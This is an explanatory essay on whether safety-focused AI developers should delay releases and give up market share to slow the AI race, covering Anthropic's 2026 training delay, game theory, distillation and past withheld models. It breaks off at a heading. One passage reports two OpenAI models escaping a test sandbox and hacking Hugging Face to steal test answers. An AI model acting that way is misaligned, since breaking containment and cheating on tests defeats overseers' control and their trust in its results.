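# Whether safety-focused AI developers should give up market share and influence to avoid speeding up the AI race

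## The choice a safety-focused developer faces

The heads of several leading AI companies think that their technology could cause a catastrophe and that competition among the companies makes one more likely. These companies repeatedly have to decide whether to release a new model or wait. Suppose one of them has a model ready that outperforms anything its rivals sell. Its managers expect that releasing it would make the rivals hurry and test less. They also expect that waiting would lose customers, leaving the company with less money to train its next model and less influence when governments write rules for AI. The companies and their critics disagree about whether it should wait anyway, as do people inside the companies.

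Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, made one such choice in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining for its next models would start in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model, in which it learns to predict text and other data. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted the time to guard the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Amodei was ready to extend the delay.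 Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

The frontier is the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds them. Restraint, or holding back, means deliberately delaying or forgoing a release, training run, publication or sale that the developer could have gone ahead with. Delays imposed by a government therefore do not count. For example, in the summer of 2026 export controls obliged Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and US officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of one of its models (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Restraint is unilateral if the developer keeps to it whatever its rivals do, and conditional if it applies only when rivals verifiably do the same. A developer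 that holds back risks its position, which is its market share, revenue, technical lead and standing with governments taken together. The technical lead is the time the nearest rival would need to match the developer's best model.

### Who the developers are

"Safety-focused" describes what a company's leaders and staff say about risk, not how they behave. Anthropic fits the description most easily. Its founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, partly because they thought it put commercial products ahead of safety (Kahn, 2025, *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. OpenAI also fits, because its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

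Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) set these statements beside one from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic: "Neither company is acting responsibly." Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and added that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

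By late 2026 the leading developers were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose Google DeepMind laboratory makes the Gemini models. In *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) judged that Meta, with its Llama models, and SpaceX, with Grok, had little influence in the market, while Microsoft and Amazon relied heavily on other companies' models. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the signatories of a White House accord on AI as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia. Chinese developers trailed the American leaders but were gaining on them with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

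The leading AI developers are hard to rank. Pejic describes a two-company race between Anthropic and Google. Eight days earlier, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had described one between Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best models had the same capability score.

The revenue gap between OpenAI and Anthropic has changed quickly. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) calculated that OpenAI's revenue was running at $13 billion a year in August 2025, well ahead of Anthropic's. By the end of July 2026 Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion a year, while OpenAI stood at a little over $40 billion in August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributed OpenAI's subsequent recovery to new models and aggressive price cuts, and noted that Anthropic's growth had slowed. This record suggests that a company that chooses to wait could lose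 customers quickly, but could also recover quickly.

### What a developer can hold back

Delaying a release can reduce both misuse and the pressure on rivals, because a release gives the model's abilities to anyone who wants to abuse them, shows competitors what is possible, and takes their customers. Anthropic paused general releases in late 2026 over concerns about misuse, and any relief for rivals was a side effect. Constantin reported that the company would wait until it had better classifiers, the separate AI models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content.

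Delaying a training run slows the developer itself. It affects rivals only later, when a release is late, and they may know about the delay only because the developer tells them. Much the same is true of limits on internal use. Anthropic has set itself a two-week wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, during which its researchers may not use that model to make later ones more capable. Customers would not notice this limit, but it is central to the issue because an unreleased model can still speed up its developer through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code.

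Published research helps rivals most directly, because it spares them the work of discovering a method themselves. In 2020, while still at OpenAI, Amodei helped formulate the scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with greater size, more data and more computing power. Kahn credits belief in those laws with driving companies to build ever bigger models. A developer that wants to slow frontier AI development therefore has reason to keep such findings to itself. But it also has reason to publish safety findings, which do good only if competitors use them. Many results fall into both categories. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

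Turning away certain customers, or offering the strongest model only to vetted ones, mainly affects misuse because it changes who can use the model. It has little effect on how fast rivals move, except that one of them may take the contract and spend the revenue on training its own models.

A developer can also decline to lobby for its own advantage. This has no immediate effect on misuse or on anyone's next model, but it affects the rules that would bind the whole field. In September 2026, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, in the same week that its chief scientist was warning against racing. In 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of playing up threats to win rules that it was best placed to meet, which economists call regulatory capture. Because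 developers are criticised both for fighting regulation and for seeking it, a company's lobbying position does not by itself show whether it is putting safety first.

### Why a race might raise the risk, and why slowing might not lower it

It takes time to find out whether a model is dangerous and to fix it. A company that expects a rival's launch next month has a reason to cut its tests short and put its best engineers on the next model instead of monitoring the current one. Developers need that time to catch problems like the one at OpenAI in July 2026, when two of its models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. By Nolan's account, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Haste may not have caused the breach,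 but a leading developer's oversight ran days behind its models, and recursive self-improvement would widen such a gap.

Many in the industry now favour a remedy called pacing, which means slowing improvement in AI capabilities without stopping development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. Even if every rival slowed down by as much, Anthropic's six weeks would provide about a ninth of one extra year.

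Slowing down delays the benefits of AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, considers that a serious loss. The extra time can also be wasted. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. On this view, a month of delay is worth more now than it was then, and its value depends on whether anyone has useful safety work to do in that time.

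Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, raises a different objection. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument serves Anthropic's interests, which is a reason to examine it closely but not to think it false. It depends on whether the rivals really are less careful and whether the pause would be long enough to leave the careful developer unable to compete.

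The same worry applies to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because China would not. Anthropic itself wants democracies to secure a commanding lead by 2028 to avoid a neck-and-neck race with the Chinese Communist Party. This is a serious objection to all American companies stopping together, but a much weaker one to a single company waiting six weeks, since the other American developers would still be at the frontier. People who use the China argument against unilateral restraint must also assume that one company's delay would make the United States as a whole lose its lead.

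### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model for this kind of situation called the prisoner's dilemma. Police question two prisoners separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. In the AI version, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or press on. The illustrative numbers below rank each developer's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

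| | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| **A presses on** | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by pressing on, because it takes B's customers. If B presses on, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by pressing on. So A presses on in either case. B reasons the same way, so both press on and get 2, when both could have had 3 by holding back.

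Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the prisoner's dilemma to "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. The signatories described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a joint slowdown possible, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Amodei had made the same comparison two years earlier in Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, when he explained why his company had held back its first Claude model in 2022. "I want to change the ecosystem so there is no prisoner's dilemma," he said.

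The table assumes that each company would most like to press on while the other waits. A developer that took Hubinger's 10% seriously might prefer that both hold back, even over winning alone. It would then do best to hold back if its rival did, and the remaining obstacle would be doubt about what the rival is doing. One proposal for removing that doubt is to embed outside safety evaluators in AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators in September 2026 without waiting for other companies.

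Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has moved from unilateral promises towards ones that depend on what its competitors do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it will do only if it is confident that they are doing the same.

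### Leading and accelerating

Anthropic justifies staying in the race with a strategy it calls the race to the top, which means competing at the frontier so that rivals copy its safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, conceded that this strategy conflicts with the wish to slow the race down. "The Race to the Top works better if you are the leading company," he wrote, since a leader can do more to raise the other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy on balance, and that the company has several times given up revenue or a good part of its lead for its mission.

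Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, however, concludes from the same admission that a company that races to superintelligence to set an example leads others to copy both its racing and its safety standards. If those standards are inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks they are, the example does not justify the added racing. Amodei also grants that a company can raise standards from second place, though less powerfully. That narrows the disagreement to whether the extra influence of being first justifies the extra speed that comes with it.

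Whether a developer should give up market share and influence depends on three things. The first is how much time its restraint would gain once rivals have responded. The second is how much its position helps safety, through the example it sets, the research it can fund and governments' willingness to listen to it. The third is whether it can sustain its restraint, or get others to share it, when each of them would gain by continuing to race.

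## How one developer speeds up the others, and how much time holding back can buy

How much time a developer gains by holding back depends on what its rivals need from it. Keeping quiet withholds some of what they need, such as proof that an expensive method works, but they get the rest anyway through investors, former employees or a third company.

### What spreads from one developer to the next

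Training a frontier model costs a lot and the method may fail, so the first company to show that a method works removes much of the risk for the others. OpenAI did so in June 2020, when it gave outside programmers access to GPT-3, a language model about ten times larger than earlier ones of its kind. DeepMind, then a separate laboratory under Google's parent company, responded by putting more resources into large language models. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources, and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, proposed pooling the company's computing power to train one giant model. Executives at both companies agreed only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

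GPT-3 was enough to persuade researchers, but executives wanted to see customers. A developer that keeps a model in-house withholds that evidence of demand. But it can rarely keep its plans entirely secret, because it has to describe them to its funders. In April 2023, the press obtained a document in which Anthropic told investors that it would build a model ten times more capable than the best at the time and spend a billion dollars on it over 18 months.

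A developer's success also attracts investment. In April 2019 OpenAI staff showed an enlarged version of their GPT-2 model to Bill Gates, the last sceptic among those at Microsoft weighing an investment. Microsoft then invested $1 billion and built OpenAI a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia chips, when researchers considered a few dozen large-scale. Chinese companies and investors began to fund very large models in earnest only after ChatGPT showed that such models could earn back their cost. If one developer had held back in 2019, investors would have had much less evidence to act on than they would if one held back now. OpenAI and Anthropic each take in tens of billions of dollars a year, so investors no longer need convincing, and money that one company declines may go to another.

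Some early OpenAI staff thought that going slowly could be dangerous, because if chips kept improving while developers waited, whoever resumed could scale up suddenly. This problem is known as hardware overhang. But AI developers are among the chipmakers' largest customers, so chipmakers build less when development slows. Both effects are small over a delay of a few weeks.

A developer that delays a release also reduces the commercial pressure on its rivals, but how much depends on who else is competing. Google competes with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so if only Anthropic waits, OpenAI's launches still push Google to release quickly.

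Know-how is harder to contain. Anthropic said in March 2023 that it generally does not publish research that makes models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. This policy keeps the details from rivals only until they work them out themselves or hire someone who knows. When Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, he brought a memo arguing for bigger language models, eight months before OpenAI made the same case publicly with GPT-3. Anthropic's founders also took what they had learned at OpenAI with them when they started a competitor.

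### Distillation

Rivals can also learn from a model without meeting anyone who built it. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model, keeps the useful answers and trains a weaker model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They then used these examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be reused.

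In September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly got around regional blocks by using grey-market resellers and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work and concluded that it significantly shortened their development times.

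Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, long after DeepSeek first published V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but the dates they give for the distillation would still be too early.

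The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. If they are right, distillation could work very quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had at most 37 days to collect the data and train on it. Moonshot probably used the data only in the last stages of training, since pretraining such a large model takes longer than that.

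Sources disagree about how much of China's AI progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as groundless and called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. Each side has an interest in its answer, because Washington is tightening its limits on chip sales to China and Chinese developers want credit for their own engineering.

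The technical limits of distillation favour the more modest view. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Pretraining also takes trillions of tokens, while the agencies describe the extraction of only billions.

Even so, delaying a release slows followers more if they rely on distillation, because they cannot distil a model they cannot query. The Shanghai researchers warned that heavy reliance on the method leaves developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If the US official is right, withholding a model for three months could delay Chinese developers for much of that time. But this works only if no comparable model is available. Moonshot allegedly drew on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, so if Anthropic withheld a model, Moonshot could turn to OpenAI's. Developers can also make copying harder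 without giving up sales. The agencies recommend that they watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

### The arithmetic of a delay

A simple formula shows how these effects combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Suppose that a leader has a new model ready and that its nearest rival needs another L weeks to match it. The leader waits for d weeks. Meanwhile its rivals work slower by a fraction r, because they feel less pressure. If r is 0.25, for example, they take four weeks to do three weeks' work. The nearest rival then needs L/(1 − r) weeks instead of L. The frontier moves when the leader stops waiting or when the rival catches up, whichever comes first, so the time gained is:

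g = min(d, L/(1 − r))

| Lead (L) | Delay (d) | Slowdown (r) | Time gained (g) | Where the leader ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 0 | 4 weeks | 8 weeks behind |
| 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 0.25 | 5.3 weeks | 6.7 weeks behind |
| 12 weeks | 6 weeks | 0 | 6 weeks | 6 weeks ahead |
| 12 weeks | 6 weeks | 0.25 | 6 weeks | 7.5 weeks ahead |

If a developer with a four-week lead delays its release by twelve weeks and its rivals keep up their pace, one of them releases an equivalent model after four weeks, and the leader's other eight weeks of waiting gain nothing. If the rivals slow down by a quarter, the gain rises to 4/0.75, or about 5.3 weeks. They would have to slow down by two-thirds for the delay to gain all twelve weeks.

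If a developer with a twelve-week lead delays its model by six weeks, the first release comes six weeks later and the developer is still first. If rivals also slow down during the delay, this gains no more time, but the leader keeps more of its lead. Rivals working a quarter slower get through only 4.5 weeks' work in those six weeks, so they still have 7.5 weeks' work left when the leader releases its model, instead of six.

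The frontier advances when the leading company releases its next model, so a company that is already behind can delay the frontier by waiting only if the leader slows down in response. If the leader's pace falls by a fraction r during the d weeks the follower waits, the leader's next model arrives r × d weeks later. A twelve-week wait therefore gains three weeks if the leader slows by 25%.

Rivals might also speed up if they see a chance to take the leader's customers. If they work a quarter faster, r is −0.25 and a four-week lead lasts only 3.2 weeks. A leader can use its lead only once, because after a rival catches up, the leader is in the same position as a follower.

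The formula treats a delay as time lost, which is accurate if the developer stops training. A developer that delays only the release can keep working on the next model, so it loses sales but not necessarily its technical lead.

### How long the leads are

The research group Epoch AI combines each AI model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead passed from one company to another five times.

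| Outgoing leader's best model | Released | Model that overtook it | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 15 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 31 March 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 6 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 3 weeks |
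| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 7 weeks |

The median interval is six weeks, so the four-week lead in the worked example is realistic and the twelve-week one is fairly long. These intervals are rough because the scores are uncertain by about three points in either direction, and Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by less than one point. The intervals are also based on release dates, and companies may have had a model ready well before they released it.

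In November 2026 the lead was even shorter. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave it a score of 174, five points above the previous high, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that gap is about four months of progress. But on 17 November, eight days after the release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2.

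The frontier moved by four months, but Anthropic was alone there for eight days, which is the better figure for L. OpenAI must have been working on its model long before it saw Fable 5.2. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.2 back for twelve weeks, a model at that level would have arrived about eight days later than it did, or eleven days later if OpenAI had worked a quarter slower. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run is also several times longer than an eight-day lead.

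Even four months may be too high an estimate. The top score rose from about 162 in June to 174 in November, roughly twice the earlier pace, and at that rate a five-point gain takes little more than two months. On the other hand, models that tie on the index can still differ, and a developer could have a longer lead in a skill that the index captures poorly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both models on Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the group's standard for an employee.

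Chinese developers are further behind. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and 2025 their models trailed American ones by seven months on average, and always by at least four. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. Kimi K3 fits this pattern. It scored 157 in July 2026, a level OpenAI had passed in March.

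The gap looks smaller on other measures. scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 came third on a competing index, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's annual AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. But a percentage is hard to convert into weeks, because the last few points on a test can take much longer to gain than the first.

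If Chinese developers are about four months (17 weeks) behind, American developers could gain far more time together than any of them could alone. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all waited twelve weeks, they would gain the full twelve, because Chinese developers would not catch up in that time. Chinese developers would also have no new American models to distil during the wait. If Anthropic alone had waited twelve weeks in November 2026, it would have gained little more than one week.

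### Whether others would build it anyway

Developers who choose not to hold back often argue that others would build the same thing anyway. If so, a delay can gain about as much time as rivals need to catch up, but not much more. For a single American developer in late 2026, that is days or weeks, so the argument is largely right. It was weaker when few companies were trying to build such models.

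Critics of Anthropic apply this point to its founders. While at OpenAI, Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, says Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand of Microsoft's new chips at once to train GPT-3, while some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. According to the critics, Amodei's team expected another company to do the same soon if OpenAI did not. Hao concluded that no other company was about to, because none in Silicon Valley or China put comparable sums into scaling before ChatGPT. One critic guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

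The charge is more convincing against OpenAI as a whole than against the people who later founded Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling work, and OpenAI's other leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also wanted to push ahead. The company might therefore have built GPT-3 without Amodei, though more slowly. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind all the GPT models, and DeepMind had Irving's memo by late 2019. Amodei wanted OpenAI to build large models quickly but not release them immediately, and he apparently did not intend GPT-3 to become a commercial product so soon. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 has publicly said that many of the critics' factual claims are wrong and that Hao is an unreliable source on the company.

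Nobody can measure how long the rivals would have taken. But if OpenAI's work brought large language models forward by even one year, holding back in 2019 could have gained more than forty times the eight days available to Anthropic in November 2026. In that case, Anthropic's founders would be partly responsible for the crowded field that now makes a delay by one company so ineffective.

The same argument applies to the money behind Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who invested in its first funding round, has argued that venture capitalists would otherwise have provided the money. That may well be true, but the argument is weak because it considers each developer separately. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may each be right that holding back alone would change little, since the others would carry on. But if all three held back, the frontier would stay where it was until a Chinese developer caught up.

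Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the risks of their field, questioned whether coming first is worth much. Grace wrote in TIME in 2023 that one side in a classic arms race can at least pull ahead and win, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case even the fastest company would lose by rushing. Grace compares the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person starts to sprint because someone less careful might do so otherwise.

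According to Grace, whether slowing down is best depends on, among other things, how much the extra time improves safety, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, and how much each additional developer adds to the danger. The formula leaves out this last factor. A developer that stays out may not delay the frontier at all, but its absence still leaves one fewer company that could make a fatal mistake.

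Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three developers reach a dangerous level of capability and that each has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If one developer stays out, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95², or just under 10%.

A safety-focused developer would answer that it is more careful than the others. If its own chance is only 1%, the total chance with all three in the race is 10.7%, and staying out would lower that total by less than one percentage point. The developer could do as much good by staying in if its research or example reduced each rival's chance from 5% to about 4.5%.

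## Four releases that were held back, and what rivals did next

Leading developers have had a language model ready and kept it from the public at least four times since 2019. OpenAI did so with GPT-2 in 2019, Google with its early chatbots, and Anthropic with Claude in 2022 and Claude Mythos in 2026. How long rivals need to catch up and whether they slow down are assumptions in the delay formula, and these cases offer some evidence on both.

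The developer's main motive was to prevent a race only in the 2022 case. In the other cases, it worried about misuse or its own reputation. The motive matters for judging the developer, but it probably made little difference to rivals, who saw the same gap in the market either way.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It released a version about a twelfth of that size but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam and abuse. Three of the announcement's seven authors, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic.

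OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce its results, but it hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI used what it learned from each version to decide about the next. Meanwhile, OpenAI gave four research organisations early access to the larger versions.

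Other developers caught up quickly. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some developers also copied OpenAI's caution about releasing models. Hugging Face decided not to release a large version, the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small model, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington kept back the larger versions of GROVER, a similar model. But OpenAI's example did not stop Nvidia from training a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was withholding.

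Students also tried to copy GPT-2. One of them, Connor Leahy at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model of the same size in about a week. He planned to publish it but decided not to after talking to other researchers. The model was much weaker than GPT-2. In *Addendum*, Leahy reported that its prediction error on one standard test was 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. He had at least as much hardware as OpenAI but did not know every detail of its method, and the differences in set-up were enough to cause the gap.

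Two master's students at Brown University did better, putting their own version of the full model online shortly after OpenAI's August release, with results similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, valued the computing power at about $50,000 and noted that the students had no previous experience in language modelling. The students had reused much of GROVER's code. Anyone could download a comparable model about six months after OpenAI's announcement, so the last three months of OpenAI's delay gained very little. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway because it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

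The delay did OpenAI little harm. GPT-2 was not a product, so the company lost no sales. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers considered the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The delay did not stop GPT-2 from attracting the money that paid for its successors, since the demonstration to Bill Gates took place while the public was still waiting for the full model.

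It is less clear whether the delay prevented any harm. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but by November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the precaution worked or that it was unnecessary. The Brown students' release makes the second explanation more likely, since a comparable model had been available to would-be abusers for more than two months by then. But OpenAI could not observe what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

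Clark later had second thoughts about this reasoning. Five years after GPT-2, he warned about using "imagined future risks" to justify present-day policy (quoted in Willison, 2024).

### Google's chatbots

Google had a capable chatbot years before ChatGPT. The engineer Daniel De Freitas started it as a side project called Meena, which Google described in a 2020 research paper. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* described the underlying technology as more powerful than anything else available at the time.

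The team wanted at least a limited release, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused, saying the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. In May 2021 the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two prerecorded conversations with LaMDA but did not let the public use it. Google considered releasing a version at its conference in May 2022, but dropped the idea after an engineer's belief that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy inside the company.

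Safety was only part of Google's reason for waiting. Current and former employees told Fox Business that executives also worried about the company's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. A start-up with no such business to protect would have had less reason to wait. Google itself said it held back because a research prototype is a long way from a product that people can safely use every day. Microsoft had learned this in 2016, when it withdrew its chatbot Tay after users got it to praise Hitler.

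De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in late 2021 because they were frustrated that they could not release their work. They founded a company that launched its own chatbots the following year. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Microsoft announced in February 2023 that it would add the same technology to its search engine, Bing.

Google's leaders had kept to their standards for about three years, but they relaxed them within ten weeks of ChatGPT's successful launch. On 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft's event, Google announced a chatbot called Bard, based partly on LaMDA. It said it wanted testers to have Bard even if it was not perfect. Both companies' previews contained factual errors, and Microsoft soon had to limit the length of chats because Bing's replies became disturbing. A year later, Google's AI-written search answers included advice to eat rocks and put glue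 on pizza.

Even so, this delay may have gained more time than any of the others. ChatGPT launched eighteen months after Google demonstrated LaMDA. If releasing LaMDA to the public would have set off the same rush of investment, Google unintentionally postponed the rush by that long. It could do so because few other companies were trying to build such a product. But LaMDA might also have failed with the public, as Tay did, in which case holding it back did not delay the rush.

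#### How much ground Google recovered

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has since called the company's approach a mistake. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, Brin (2025) said that Google was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He also said that Google had invested too little in computing power after it published the transformer in 2017. Its reluctance to release a chatbot was therefore only one of two reasons Google lost ground. A developer that delayed releases but kept investing would probably fall less far behind.

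Google caught up completely on technical ability. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on Epoch AI's index in March 2025, 28 months after the launch of ChatGPT. Axios reported in *Google creates "code red" scramble for its AI rivals* (2025) that by December, OpenAI's Sam Altman had issued a "code red" alert and called for an intense push to improve ChatGPT. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, led one AI index in October 2026.

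Google has recovered only part of the audience. *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, compared the main chatbots using figures from the market research companies Similarweb and Sensor Tower.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits to AI websites, October 2026 (Similarweb) | 55.7% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| Share of the market for AI assistant apps, end of May 2026 (Sensor Tower) | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |

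Gemini's share of website visits had been 13.6% a year earlier and peaked at about 27.8% around May 2026 before falling. The website figures leave out mobile apps, where Google is stronger because Android phones come with Gemini. The app figure was also the first to show ChatGPT with less than half the market, which *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June. ChatGPT and Gemini are closer in number of users. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users on 3 June 2026, and Google announced the same milestone for Gemini ten weeks later.

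A developer can lose the lead and win it back, as Google did, but Google had unusual advantages. Brin credited its research, data centres and the AI chips it had been designing for about 12 years. Google could also put Gemini into products people already used, such as its search engine and Gmail, and cover the costs with advertising, which brought in $77 billion in one quarter of 2026.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026) compared this with Microsoft's failure in mobile phones. Microsoft was also rich and late, and it bought the phone maker Nokia for $7.2 billion, but it never caught up with Apple and Google. Money and existing customers help a company that has fallen behind, but they do not guarantee its recovery.

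### Claude in 2022

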